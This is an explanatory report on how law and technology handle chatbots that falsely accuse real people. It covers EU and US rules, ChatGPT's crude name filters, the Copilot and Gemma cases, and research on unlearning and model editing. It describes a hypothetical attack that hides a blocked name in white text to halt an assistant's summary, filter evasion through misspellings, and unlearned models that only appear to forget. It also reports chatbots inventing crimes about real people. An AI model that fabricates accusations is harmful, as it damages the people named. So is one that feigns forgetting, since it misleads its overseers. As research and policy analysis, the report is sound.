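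Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. They must do so within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or a representative, and must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers realistic AI-made images as well as real ones, but not written accusations. It mainly applies to services that host users' content.

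Such a short deadline is workable because a reviewer can usually see that an image is intimate, whereas a claim of fraud may take longer to check. But the Act has no procedure for the uploader to object, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, which encourages them to remove too much. If a chatbot makes a serious accusation, its developer could meet a 48-hour deadline by temporarily blocking the claim and then investigating. A mistaken block would do limited harm if it covered only that claim and ended when the developer found good evidence that the claim was true.

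### Whether the Act covers chatbots and AI search

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, which PYMNTS says excludes all other uses. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to fundamental rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons says OpenAI must also undergo annual independent audits and set up a separate compliance function.

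Weber cannot use these rules to appeal, because the rights to an internal complaint and a dispute body apply to online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. An auditor might criticise how OpenAI handles complaints in general, but would not decide whether ChatGPT had confused Weber with another man.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that answers queries, including by searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, expects the designation to cover answers that rely on retrieval but perhaps not ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find no sign that the decision separates search from chat, and think the chat function could count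 as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If Stan is right, the designation would cover an accusation that ChatGPT found on a website but might not cover one it made up without searching.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) would apply more of the Act to ChatGPT. It argues that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries, and that ChatGPT also resembles a platform because users can create custom versions of it, called GPTs. If this is right, OpenAI would at least need a reporting procedure under Article 16. But the stored queries are text that users wrote, and the false answer comes from the model. The argument works better when a user has written an accusation into a custom GPT and published it.

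In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Joan Barata doubts that ChatGPT should even be classed as a search engine. He argues that only some of its features are strictly search, and that the law should distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers. This distinction is difficult to apply to a product that does both in one reply. The EU's AI Act supports the Commission here. According to one of its recitals, a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer may count as a search engine.

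Calling ChatGPT a platform would have had a disadvantage for non-users. Stan points out that platform law shields companies from liability for content that others provide, so the label would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content. Weber might have been able to appeal but found it harder to sue. Lawmakers could avoid this trade-off by extending the complaint and dispute procedures to AI answers without extending the liability protection, which the Munich court refused to apply to AI Overviews.

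AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated under the Act in 2023. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and other companies how they were reducing the risks of generative AI, including false answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using the Act's data access rules to study whether the overviews harm news sites by taking away their readers. The Commission does not appear to have decided that a person falsely described in an overview has a right to file an internal complaint or go to a dispute body.

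### An independent second look for non-users

If OpenAI refuses a request, the person can complain to a data protection authority, but Holmen's complaint was still pending after 20 months. A firm cannot make such a complaint. An independent body that decided cases in about two months, free of charge, would help both people and firms. Like a second reviewer at the developer, it could catch simple mistakes, but it would have less reason to accept an easy fix that does not work.

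Such a body would need a standard for judging accuracy, since a developer's own policies may not contain one. It would also need evidence that only the developer has:

| Evidence from the developer | What the body could check |
|---|---|
| The complaint, the reply and the reviewer's notes | Whether the reviewer answered every disputed claim |
| The disputed answer, if the developer still has it, with the question, date and model version | Whether the system made the accusation, and in what context |
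| Copies of any pages the system retrieved | Whether they support the claim and concern the right person |
| All the test questions and answers, including failures | Whether the claim still appears under other wordings |
| A description of the fix and the products it covers | Whether it removes the accusation without hiding everything else about the person |

The developer could remove users' names and unrelated parts of their conversations before sending this material. That should address most of YouTube's privacy objection, because the body can review what the system wrote without knowing who asked.

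The body could also question the chatbot directly, which is an advantage over a body that has to ask a platform for a deleted post. If the chatbot repeats the accusation, the body has direct evidence that the fix failed. The developer's test records still matter if it doesn't, since they should cover more wordings of the question.

A developer might send the dispute settlement body nothing, as platforms often do. A default decision for the complainant would then help only if it had consequences, such as requiring the developer to block the specific accusation until it supplied the evidence. This seems fair for a claim that may have no source. But if the chatbot was summarising a newspaper investigation, the body should hear from the newspaper before ordering a permanent block, because the developer may have little interest in defending someone else's reporting.

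## Output filters: the names ChatGPT refused to write

A developer's quickest fix after a complaint is an output filter, a check outside the model that blocks or replaces its text. Because a filter needs no retraining, OpenAI could offer to block answers about Schrems even though it said it could not correct his date of birth. At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered by accident that some of these filters were crude.

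People who asked "Who is David Mayer?" saw ChatGPT start an answer, delete it and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the name triggered this error anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, and that the error ended the chat. Users soon found five more such names, which Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

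### What the six people had complained about

Hood's complaint is the best documented. As chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he discovered in 2005 that the company was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. ChatGPT falsely described him as a culprit in the bribery who had spent 30 months in jail. Hood, by then a mayor near Melbourne, learned of the false account from members of the public (Fortune, 2023).

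Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March 2023 and gave it 28 days to fix the errors, according to Reason's *Australian Mayor Threatening Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Libel*. Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that even finding out whom to write to had been hard. He said OpenAI first ignored the letter and, after several reminders, relied on its disclaimer. OpenAI later changed the newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly and made the older one return an error.

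Hood dropped his planned lawsuit, mainly because of the cost. The fix had also reduced the damages he could expect, and Wilding (2024) notes that he would have struggled to prove that many people had read the claim. Wilding also reports that ChatGPT 4 no longer repeated it by February 2024. Hood's name still caused an error that December, so the block seems to have stayed in place after it was no longer needed.

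ChatGPT falsely reported that Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had been accused of sexual harassment on a student trip to Alaska. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that the trip never happened and that the *Washington Post* article ChatGPT cited did not exist. He criticised the error publicly but did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him.

The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Scorza, an Italian lawyer, had posted on X about using data protection law to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked for a block and didn't know why there was one. Nobody seems to have found a complaint by Faber, a television presenter.

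It isn't certain which David Mayer the filter was meant for. One candidate is a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias, and The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes how this disrupted the historian's travel, bank transactions and correspondence. OpenAI would not say whether these problems were connected to the block.

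OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It then removed the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It did not explain the other blocks. Turley suspects that ChatGPT had told false stories about all six people. This is confirmed for him and Hood but not for the rest.

The latest dated test appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, found that ChatGPT still would not discuss Turley. The columnist Ted Rall, in a piece carried by ArcaMax, says that it refused to discuss him too. It is unknown whether any of these blocks remain in 2026. OpenAI's current promise to keep information out of ChatGPT's answers doesn't settle this, because either a block on the whole name or a narrower filter would satisfy it. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty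 by publishing how many names it blocks, without listing them.

### What goes wrong when a filter matches only a name

The Wall Street Journal describes the rule behind the error as an if-then instruction. If the text contains "David Mayer", the product deletes the answer and prints the message. Such a rule only compares characters, so it blocks answers about anyone named David Mayer. A teacher who pasted in a class list that included a David Mayer would have lost the conversation.

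As in Schrems's case, the block also hides true information about the person it is meant to protect. The Supreme Court of Victoria praised Hood's courage in reporting the bribery, but ChatGPT could not mention that. Someone who had heard the false story also could not ask ChatGPT whether it was true. Turley describes the choice as being a "gangster or a ghost" and asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten.

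An unexplained block can attract attention too. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a conspiracy-theory forum. Many of them contained speculation about a member of the Rothschild banking family, who told the *Guardian* that he had not asked for a block.

An exact-match filter also misses misspelled surnames and answers that refer to Hood only as "the mayor who used to work for Note Printing Australia". A developer can add common misspellings, but each one may block the names of more unrelated people. 404 Media did find that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the error, as one would expect from a filter that checks the output, where the name would be spelled correctly.

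Zoeller (2024) warned in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name* that people could also use the block maliciously. Suppose a shop hides a blocked name in white text on its refund page, and a customer asks an AI assistant to summarise the page. If the filter checks the pages the assistant reads, or the assistant repeats the name, the summary stops and the customer doesn't find out why. Anyone who knows a blocked name could do this, and the six names were in the news.

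A filter protects people only in the products that use it. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT's Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns* reports that developers could still get GPT-4 models to write the names through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build products on its models. A false story about Hood could therefore still have appeared in those products.

Techdirt considers name blocks a cheap way to avoid nuisance legal threats but doubts they can work for large numbers of people. It would rather hold users responsible if they publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. That wouldn't help a job applicant if the employer believes a false claim about him and tells no one.

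### Filters that look for a claim

A filter can check more than the name. The table shows how several designs would handle the claim that Hood went to jail for bribery.

| What the filter looks for | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The name | "Brian Hood" | Stops all answers about him and his namesakes |
| The name and an identifying detail | "Brian Hood" with "Hepburn" or "mayor" | Misses answers without the detail and still hides true information about him |
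| The name and words from the accusation | "Brian Hood" with "bribery" or "jail" | Stops the true story that he reported the bribery |
| The claim itself | Any statement that this Brian Hood was guilty of the bribery | Can misread denials, quotations and hints |

The last design needs a classifier, usually a second language model that reads the question and the draft answer. It must identify the person the draft is about, even where the draft uses only "he", and then determine whether the draft presents the reported claim as true. It should flag both "Hood went to jail" and "the court sent Hood to prison for 30 months", but not "ChatGPT falsely said that Hood went to jail".

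The classifier gives each draft a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more false answers but also blocks more harmless ones. To save money, the developer can first use a loose name match, which allows for misspellings, and run the classifier only on the answers that match. A loose match does little harm because it doesn't block anything by itself. But it could still miss an answer that identifies Hood only by his job.

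This is close to the filter Volokh proposes, in which developers block a specific falsehood once they are notified of it. A broader filter that would suit Starbuck would block any serious accusation without a reliable source. If OpenAI had applied such a filter to everyone, it would have blocked the harassment story about Turley, because the article ChatGPT cited did not exist.

### When the false claim is rare

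Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers a month that mention a certain name, and 50 of them repeat a false claim. A classifier catches 95% of those 50 and wrongly stops 1% of the other 99,950. It then blocks about 48 false answers and 1,000 harmless ones. The share of blocked answers that were false is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 50}{0.95 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 99{,}950} \approx 4.5\%.$$

A filter that sounds accurate is therefore wrong about 21 of every 22 answers it blocks, because harmless answers are so much more common than false ones. It is still far better than blocking the name, which would stop all 99,950 harmless answers. The filter would still let through two or three false answers each month.

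Wrongly flagged harmless answers matter less if the filter sends a suspicious draft back to the model for another attempt, and the product refuses to answer only if the second draft is flagged too. Suppose the second draft repeats the claim in half of the 48 false cases, and the filter again catches 95% of these. Suppose it also wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless answers a second time, because the same question tends to produce the same confusion.

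| Method | False answers that reach readers | Harmless answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | 0 | 99,950 |
| Block answers that the classifier flags | 2 or 3 | About 1,000 |
| Regenerate once, then block | About 4 | About 100 |

Regenerating lets through slightly more false answers but loses far fewer harmless ones. Most false alarms now cause only a short delay, so the developer can use a more sensitive classifier. Each month, one that caught 99% of false answers and flagged 5% of harmless ones would send back about 5,000 harmless drafts and miss, on average, less than one false answer on the first pass.

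The second draft can also contain a new false accusation that the filter doesn't recognise. The instruction for the second attempt should therefore be to leave out any accusation the model cannot support, rather than just to try again.

A product can regenerate an answer without the user noticing only if it checks the draft before displaying it. In 2024 ChatGPT showed text as it wrote it and deleted filtered text afterwards, so a quick reader could see the start of an accusation. Checking each sentence before it appears would avoid this but add a small delay.

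### The court reporter and Copilot

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it handled the articles on his culture blog. The Decoder reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a dishonest mortician who had exploited grieving women. He had covered the trials of the people it confused him with. Heise later attributed what seems to be the same case to ChatGPT.

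Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person had written the text. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Bavaria's data protection authority then contacted Microsoft and the accusations disappeared. They reappeared in Copilot's answers a few days later.

Microsoft does not seem to have explained what it changed or why the change failed. Copilot could search the web, so it may have found the same court reports and confused Bernklau with the defendants again. Someone who tested Copilot only on the first day would have closed the complaint too early.

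Bernklau's case is also hard to filter, because a true sentence about his reporting can contain both "Bernklau" and "child abuse". The filter has to distinguish the journalist from the man on trial. Misspellings can get past a filter too. When a user typed "martin beernklau", Copilot discussed the case, though it correctly called the accusations false.

Copilot had also given out Bernklau's full address and telephone number and offered directions to his home. A filter for the accusations would not block these, so he would need a separate filter for the contact details. That filter is technically simpler because addresses and telephone numbers have a fairly fixed form.

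### Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio

In autumn 2025 Google went further than blocking a name and removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Gemma is a family of models that developers can also download and run themselves.

Someone asked Gemma whether the US senator Marsha Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Gemma described an allegation, supposedly from a 1987 campaign, by a state trooper who said his relationship with Blackburn had involved "non-consensual acts". Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that none of it was true and that the campaign had taken place in 1998. The links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles.

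Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through an API. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports Google's explanation that it had not meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. That is a fair reason to remove the model from a website where people will ask such questions anyway, but removing it does not correct the claim about Blackburn. In a second letter on 21 November, she complained that Google had failed to respond meaningfully (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025).

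For AI Studio's users, withdrawing the model had the same effect as a filter that blocks every answer. Google could hardly withdraw Gemini or Search each time somebody complained. It also couldn't withdraw the copies that developers had already downloaded, and anyone running one can leave out any filter Google recommends.

### Filters as a substitute for unlearning

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tests two low-compute alternatives to unlearning by further training, which requires a set of examples and repeated changes to the model's weights. One adds an instruction not to discuss the subject, and the other filters the model's inputs and outputs. Both achieved results comparable to those of further training.

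Later tests using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, were less favourable to filters. A lower score means a method has suppressed more of that knowledge. Filtering reduced a model's score on the biology questions from 70.9% to 51.4%, while an unlearning method called RMU reduced it to 28.3%. The filter did better on the cybersecurity questions, where the model scored 29.7% with the filter and 48.3% with RMU. But the filter also cut the model's rating for ordinary conversation from 7.99 to 1.93 out of 10, probably because it interfered with many harmless answers. RMU reduced that rating only to 7.19.

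These tests are only a rough guide to complaints like Hood's because they concern whole fields of knowledge. A filter for one accusation against one person covers much less and should interfere far less often.

Thaker and colleagues don't present filters as a general solution, and they argue that researchers need better ways to distinguish the effects of a filter from those of further training. If a filter can pass an unlearning test while the model's weights stay the same, the test measures what users see, not what the model can still produce. Hood mainly wanted people to stop reading that he had been to jail, so a filter may be enough for him in ChatGPT itself.

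## Unlearning and model editing: changing what the model itself says about a person

Unlearning and model editing, unlike filters, change a model's weights, so they affect every product that runs the changed model. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on small open models and true facts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they would work on invented accusations like the one against Holmen.

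### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to delete every document that mentions them and retrain from scratch, which Staufer calls "exact unlearning". The new model has never processed those documents, so it retains nothing from them. Researchers judge methods that need less computation by how closely they match this result.

Retraining the model without the data costs too much to do for a single complaint, because the developer would have to repeat the whole training run. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls it infeasible for large models, and adds that a model may have learned one fact from many documents, which makes it very hard to find them all. A developer can avoid an extra training run by leaving the data out of the next model it trains, as OpenAI told the Garante it does, but the complainant then has to wait for that model.

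Retraining may also do little about an invented claim. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model can produce a false statement that its training data never contained. Removing the pages that name Holmen would leave the model with less information about him without making it less likely to invent claims.

### Unlearning step by step

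Most unlearning methods take the finished model and train it a little further. One of the simplest is Gradient Difference, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested in *TOFU*. The developer prepares a forget set $S_F$, containing questions and answers about the person, and a retain set $S_R$, containing material the model should keep. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the loss is the model's average surprise at each word fragment of the answer:

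$$\ell(x,w) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question with its answer and $w$ stands for the weights. Ordinary training lowers this loss. Gradient Difference raises it on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w),$$

where $L$ is the average loss over a set. At each step, the program takes some examples about the person and a random sample of the others, works out which small change to each weight would lower $L_{\text{diff}}$, and makes that change. Surprise has no upper limit, so the first term never tells the program to stop. If training goes on too long or the retain set is poor, the model can lose much more than the facts about the person.

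To test such methods, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained two small models on this material, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were invented, the researchers could also train a comparison model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten.

When two authors were to be forgotten, a statistical test could still distinguish the unlearned models from the comparison model, whichever of the four methods was used. With more authors, some models passed the test but had become useless. One unlearned model ended its answer about an author's career with "running running running". The damage was worst on subjects similar to the forgotten authors. When Gradient Difference removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated quickly and answers about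 real authors less so, while general knowledge hardly changed.

Part of the damage comes from the training text. A sentence about a person also contains many words unrelated to the fact in question, and *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the loss penalises those words too. A forget set full of sentences such as "Brian Hood went to jail for bribery" would also make the model worse at writing about jail.

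#### Real public figures

Jin and colleagues tested unlearning on facts about 200 famous people that the models had learned in their original training. They used direct questions, fill-in-the-blank prompts, and tricks such as role play. They also asked about "neighbouring" facts that the model should keep. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer answer correctly when asked who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still answer correctly when asked who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

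The table gives results, averaged over 100 people, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that forgot one person at a time. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply.

| Method | Direct questions (lower is better) | Fill in the blank (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 85.9 | 90.7 |
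| Gradient ascent: raise the loss on text about the person | 31.6 | 39.1 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO): a modified form of gradient ascent | 21.0 | 33.4 | 72.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO): reward made-up descriptions of the person | 38.5 | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| Rejection tuning: train the reply "I do not know the answer" | 13.4 | 72.7 | 67.4 |

Rejection tuning did best on direct questions, but fill-in-the-blank sentences still drew out most of the facts. Forgetting several people at once was harder. Gradient ascent began to severely degrade the model at 30 people, far fewer than the number of delisting requests Google receives. Famous people are probably the hardest case, though, and Maini and colleagues are more optimistic about private individuals who appear in the training data only a few times.

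### Whether other questions bring the fact back

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, ran a more demanding test. They chose four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They collected 25 facts about each topic and asked about them in three ways: directly, naming the topic ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"); in reverse, giving the answer and asking for the topic; and indirectly, replacing the name with a description such as "the disaster of January 1986". Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the model didn't reveal it in response to any of them.

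They first trained a small Llama model to forget the Challenger facts using direct questions alone. NPO appeared to work when the model was asked direct questions, which revealed 16% of the facts, down from 92%. Across all the question types, however, the model still revealed 96%. With RMU, the method that did well against filters on biology questions, the model revealed 4% of the facts on direct questions but 100% across all types. When the researchers added reverse questions and a better retain set to the training, the share revealed across all types fell to 12% with NPO but stayed at 100% with RMU.

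A developer unlearning the claim about Holmen would therefore need to train on questions such as "Which father killed two boys in Trondheim?" as well as on questions containing his name. The developer would also need to choose the retain set carefully, because after the narrower training, most models could not answer a simple question about the letters in the word "Challenger". Hood's surname is an ordinary word, so careless unlearning might damage answers about car bonnets or Robin Hood.

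With the better training data, Peleg and colleagues then removed all four topics one after another. These are their results for the same Llama model:

| Method | Facts that some question still revealed | Gibberish answers on the forgotten topics | Correct answers on the closest facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Gradient Difference | 38% | 84.1% | 17.3% |
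| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| JensUn++, their own method | 3% | 0% | 38.7% |

JensUn++ is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. However, models still lost some of the facts closest to those being removed, and questions on the Spears topic could still reveal 12% of what was meant to be removed. The models in these tests had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots, and the researchers knew exactly which facts to remove.

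Questions in another language may also reveal facts that a model was meant to unlearn. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) repeated the TOFU test in ten languages and found that unlearning in one had only a slight effect on the others. After unlearning in English, an NPO model still gave the facts in French, whereas a Gradient Difference model did not. Peleg and colleagues also tried French and Spanish questions, role play and other tricks, which raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points. English questions had already revealed 29% after NPO, so the small increase is weak reassurance for that method, but JensUn++ stayed at 3%. A Norwegian complainant should still want tests in Norwegian.

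A model that no longer answers questions about someone may still use information about them. In *ShadowBench* (2026), a model being trained to unlearn Elon Musk stopped giving the correct answers after one pass through the training data, but it continued to identify him in indirect puzzles until the training had damaged the model as a whole. A developer that stopped after the first pass would have thought the unlearning had worked.

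### Compression and further training

People who run models on their own computers often compress them by storing each weight less precisely. The usual method, quantization, rounds every weight to one of a small number of values. With values spaced $\Delta$ apart, starting at $w_{\min}$, a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right) + w_{\min}.$$

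*QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning. If the old and new values of a weight round to the same number, the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning moves a weight in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by about $10^{-6}$, whereas 4-bit compression rounds weights to values about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ apart. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, only about one weight in 840 would end up different after compression.

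The model's original knowledge survives this rounding much better. Staufer noticed negligible differences in what full-precision and 4-bit models had memorised about people. Compression can therefore undo unlearning while leaving the original facts in place. In tests on news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit compression.

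Newer unlearning methods hold up better when the model is compressed. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after 8-bit or 4-bit compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised a score for remembered facts by 9 points to 29 on news, but lowered it by 5 points to 25 on books. The type of fact may matter too. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that compression barely restored details such as postcodes and social insurance numbers.

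Further training can also bring removed facts back, even when the new material has nothing to do with them. This is a risk because developers keep training their models and companies adapt them to their own products. With JensUn++ on the small Llama model, the first three topics stayed forgotten while the researchers removed the fourth. When they instead removed all four topics at once and then trained the models further on the retain set, JensUn++ again kept the most facts from returning.

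### Editing a single association

Model editing suits a complaint like Schrems's, where a correct answer exists and only one fact has to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle".

To find where a model recalls such facts, they scrambled its internal representation of the subject's name, then restored one piece at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Layers in the middle of the network mattered most as the model processed the last fragment of the name. Each of these layers multiplies a list of numbers $k$ by a table of weights $W$. Meng and colleagues think of $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and of the result $Wk$ as a value that carries facts about it. To make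 the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on the name after about 50 short random texts and averages the keys that the chosen layer receives. The average, $k_*$, represents the Space Needle in any context.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer produces it. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
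3. It changes the weights so that the key now produces the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The table $C$ describes how keys usually vary, which helps keep this change small. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

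The first step suggests a problem for people with common names. Because ROME averages over random contexts, it would compute much the same key for both Daniel Webers. An edit to clear one of them would probably change the answers about the other.

#### Editing under ordinary conditions

On a test of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ordinary further training did so 99.6% of the time. A version of that training that limits how far each weight can move did so 92.3% of the time, but only 47.2% when the question was worded differently. Rewording can also defeat more advanced editing methods, as Nolte and colleagues showed when they edited the US president's name.

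Many such scores are also too high. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a common shortcut called teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer and checks whether it predicts each next fragment. If the model gets the second word wrong, it is still given the right one before predicting the third, whereas a chatbot in real use has to continue from its own mistake. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method it tested did worse when the model had to write the whole answer itself, and that the weaker methods lost the most.

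A developer handling complaints would also have to make many edits to the same model. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that after thousands of edits, older methods often produced garbage or lost the earlier corrections. Newer methods last longer. *EngramEdit* (2026) kept its edits working across different wordings through 5,000 changes, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested up to 2 million, so the number of edits may no longer be the main obstacle. But these tests use trivia with definite answers, such as which river a ferry crosses.

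Making several corrections about one person may be harder than making one. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for repeated edits to the same subject. In its test of successive edits, the method's overall score on a Llama model fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Starbuck sued over 22 outputs, so a developer that edited each accusation separately could quickly reach 20 to 40 edits.

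### When there is nothing to forget

Unlearning removes something the model has learned, and editing replaces one fact with another. These methods may not work for an invented crime, because the model may never have learned it and there may be no correct fact to replace it with. In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question about a late chemistry professor in two separate conversations. ChatGPT got his date of death and the authorship of his work wrong both times, but in different ways. If the model had stored one false date, it would probably have repeated it.

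A developer could still put the accusation itself in the forget set and raise the loss on "Holmen murdered two of his sons". But a model's probabilities for the next word fragment always add up to one, so making "murdered" less likely makes other words more likely. If the sentence so far still reads like a crime report, the replacement may be "kidnapped", a new accusation that the original complaint didn't cover.

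Removing true facts can have the same effect. Peleg and colleagues asked their unlearned models which widely publicised incident of 2007 came to define Spears's crisis. The models were supposed to forget the true answer, that she shaved her head. The Gradient Difference model instead mentioned child abuse allegations, and the NPO model mentioned a leaked sex tape. Someone who asks a developer to make a model forget an embarrassing but true episode could end up with the model making a much more damaging false claim about them.

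RWKU's results show how training can encourage a model to make things up. DPO rewarded the model for made-up descriptions of the person it was supposed to forget, and its score on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell from 53.5 to 25.8. The model had apparently learned to make things up more generally. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) therefore scores recalled facts, plausible errors and fabrication separately. It found that recall and fabrication move in opposite directions when the target knowledge is closely linked to other knowledge. If a test checks only whether the old fact is gone, a model that replaces it with a new libel will pass.

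Some researchers have started to use unlearning specifically to remove fabrications. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares a model's answers with trusted evidence, traces the unsupported parts to a small number of pathways inside the model, and weakens those pathways. This might help if the model has learned a wrong association, as with Bernklau and the crimes he reported on. The paper acknowledges that correction may be the better remedy where the model lacks knowledge. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which deals with invented software package names, describes how aggressive unlearning harms the model, while cautious unlearning lets it fill the gap with new fabrications.

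### Training a model to say it does not know

The most promising way out is to train the model towards a particular answer instead of merely away from one. TOFU included a simple version that keeps the questions about the person but replaces the answers with phrases such as "I do not know the answer":

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R, w) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}}, w)$$

Both terms now have a plus sign, so the program lowers the loss on the new replies instead of raising it on the old ones. This also gives the training a definite target, which for Holmen would be an accurate reply. The developer wouldn't need to find out where the murder story came from.

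The training can easily be superficial. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on dangerous scientific knowledge and found that all of them fell short on honesty. Training on "I don't know" mostly taught models to link certain wordings to that phrase. One such model often declined to answer open questions but still picked the right answers in a multiple-choice test. The researchers also measured how often a model declined a question and then declined again after a mild follow-up. For example, a model that declines 80% of questions and repeats half of those refusals would score 40%. Their own method scored nearly twice as high as the next best.

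JensUn++ gets much of its advantage from better training for refusals. Peleg and colleagues based the wording of the refusals on the model's own replies to questions about things that do not exist, so that it would be natural for the model to produce. They also trained the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. A model that had begun "Holmen is a Norwegian man who" could still stop before making the accusation.

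The choice of forget set also affects this. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds the forget set from the model's own output about a person. In one example from TOFU, the full method produced an uncertain answer about an invented author, while weaker versions either repeated the original fact or made up a different one. The model retrained without the author's data produced only repetitive text, so even exact unlearning doesn't guarantee a sensible "I don't know".

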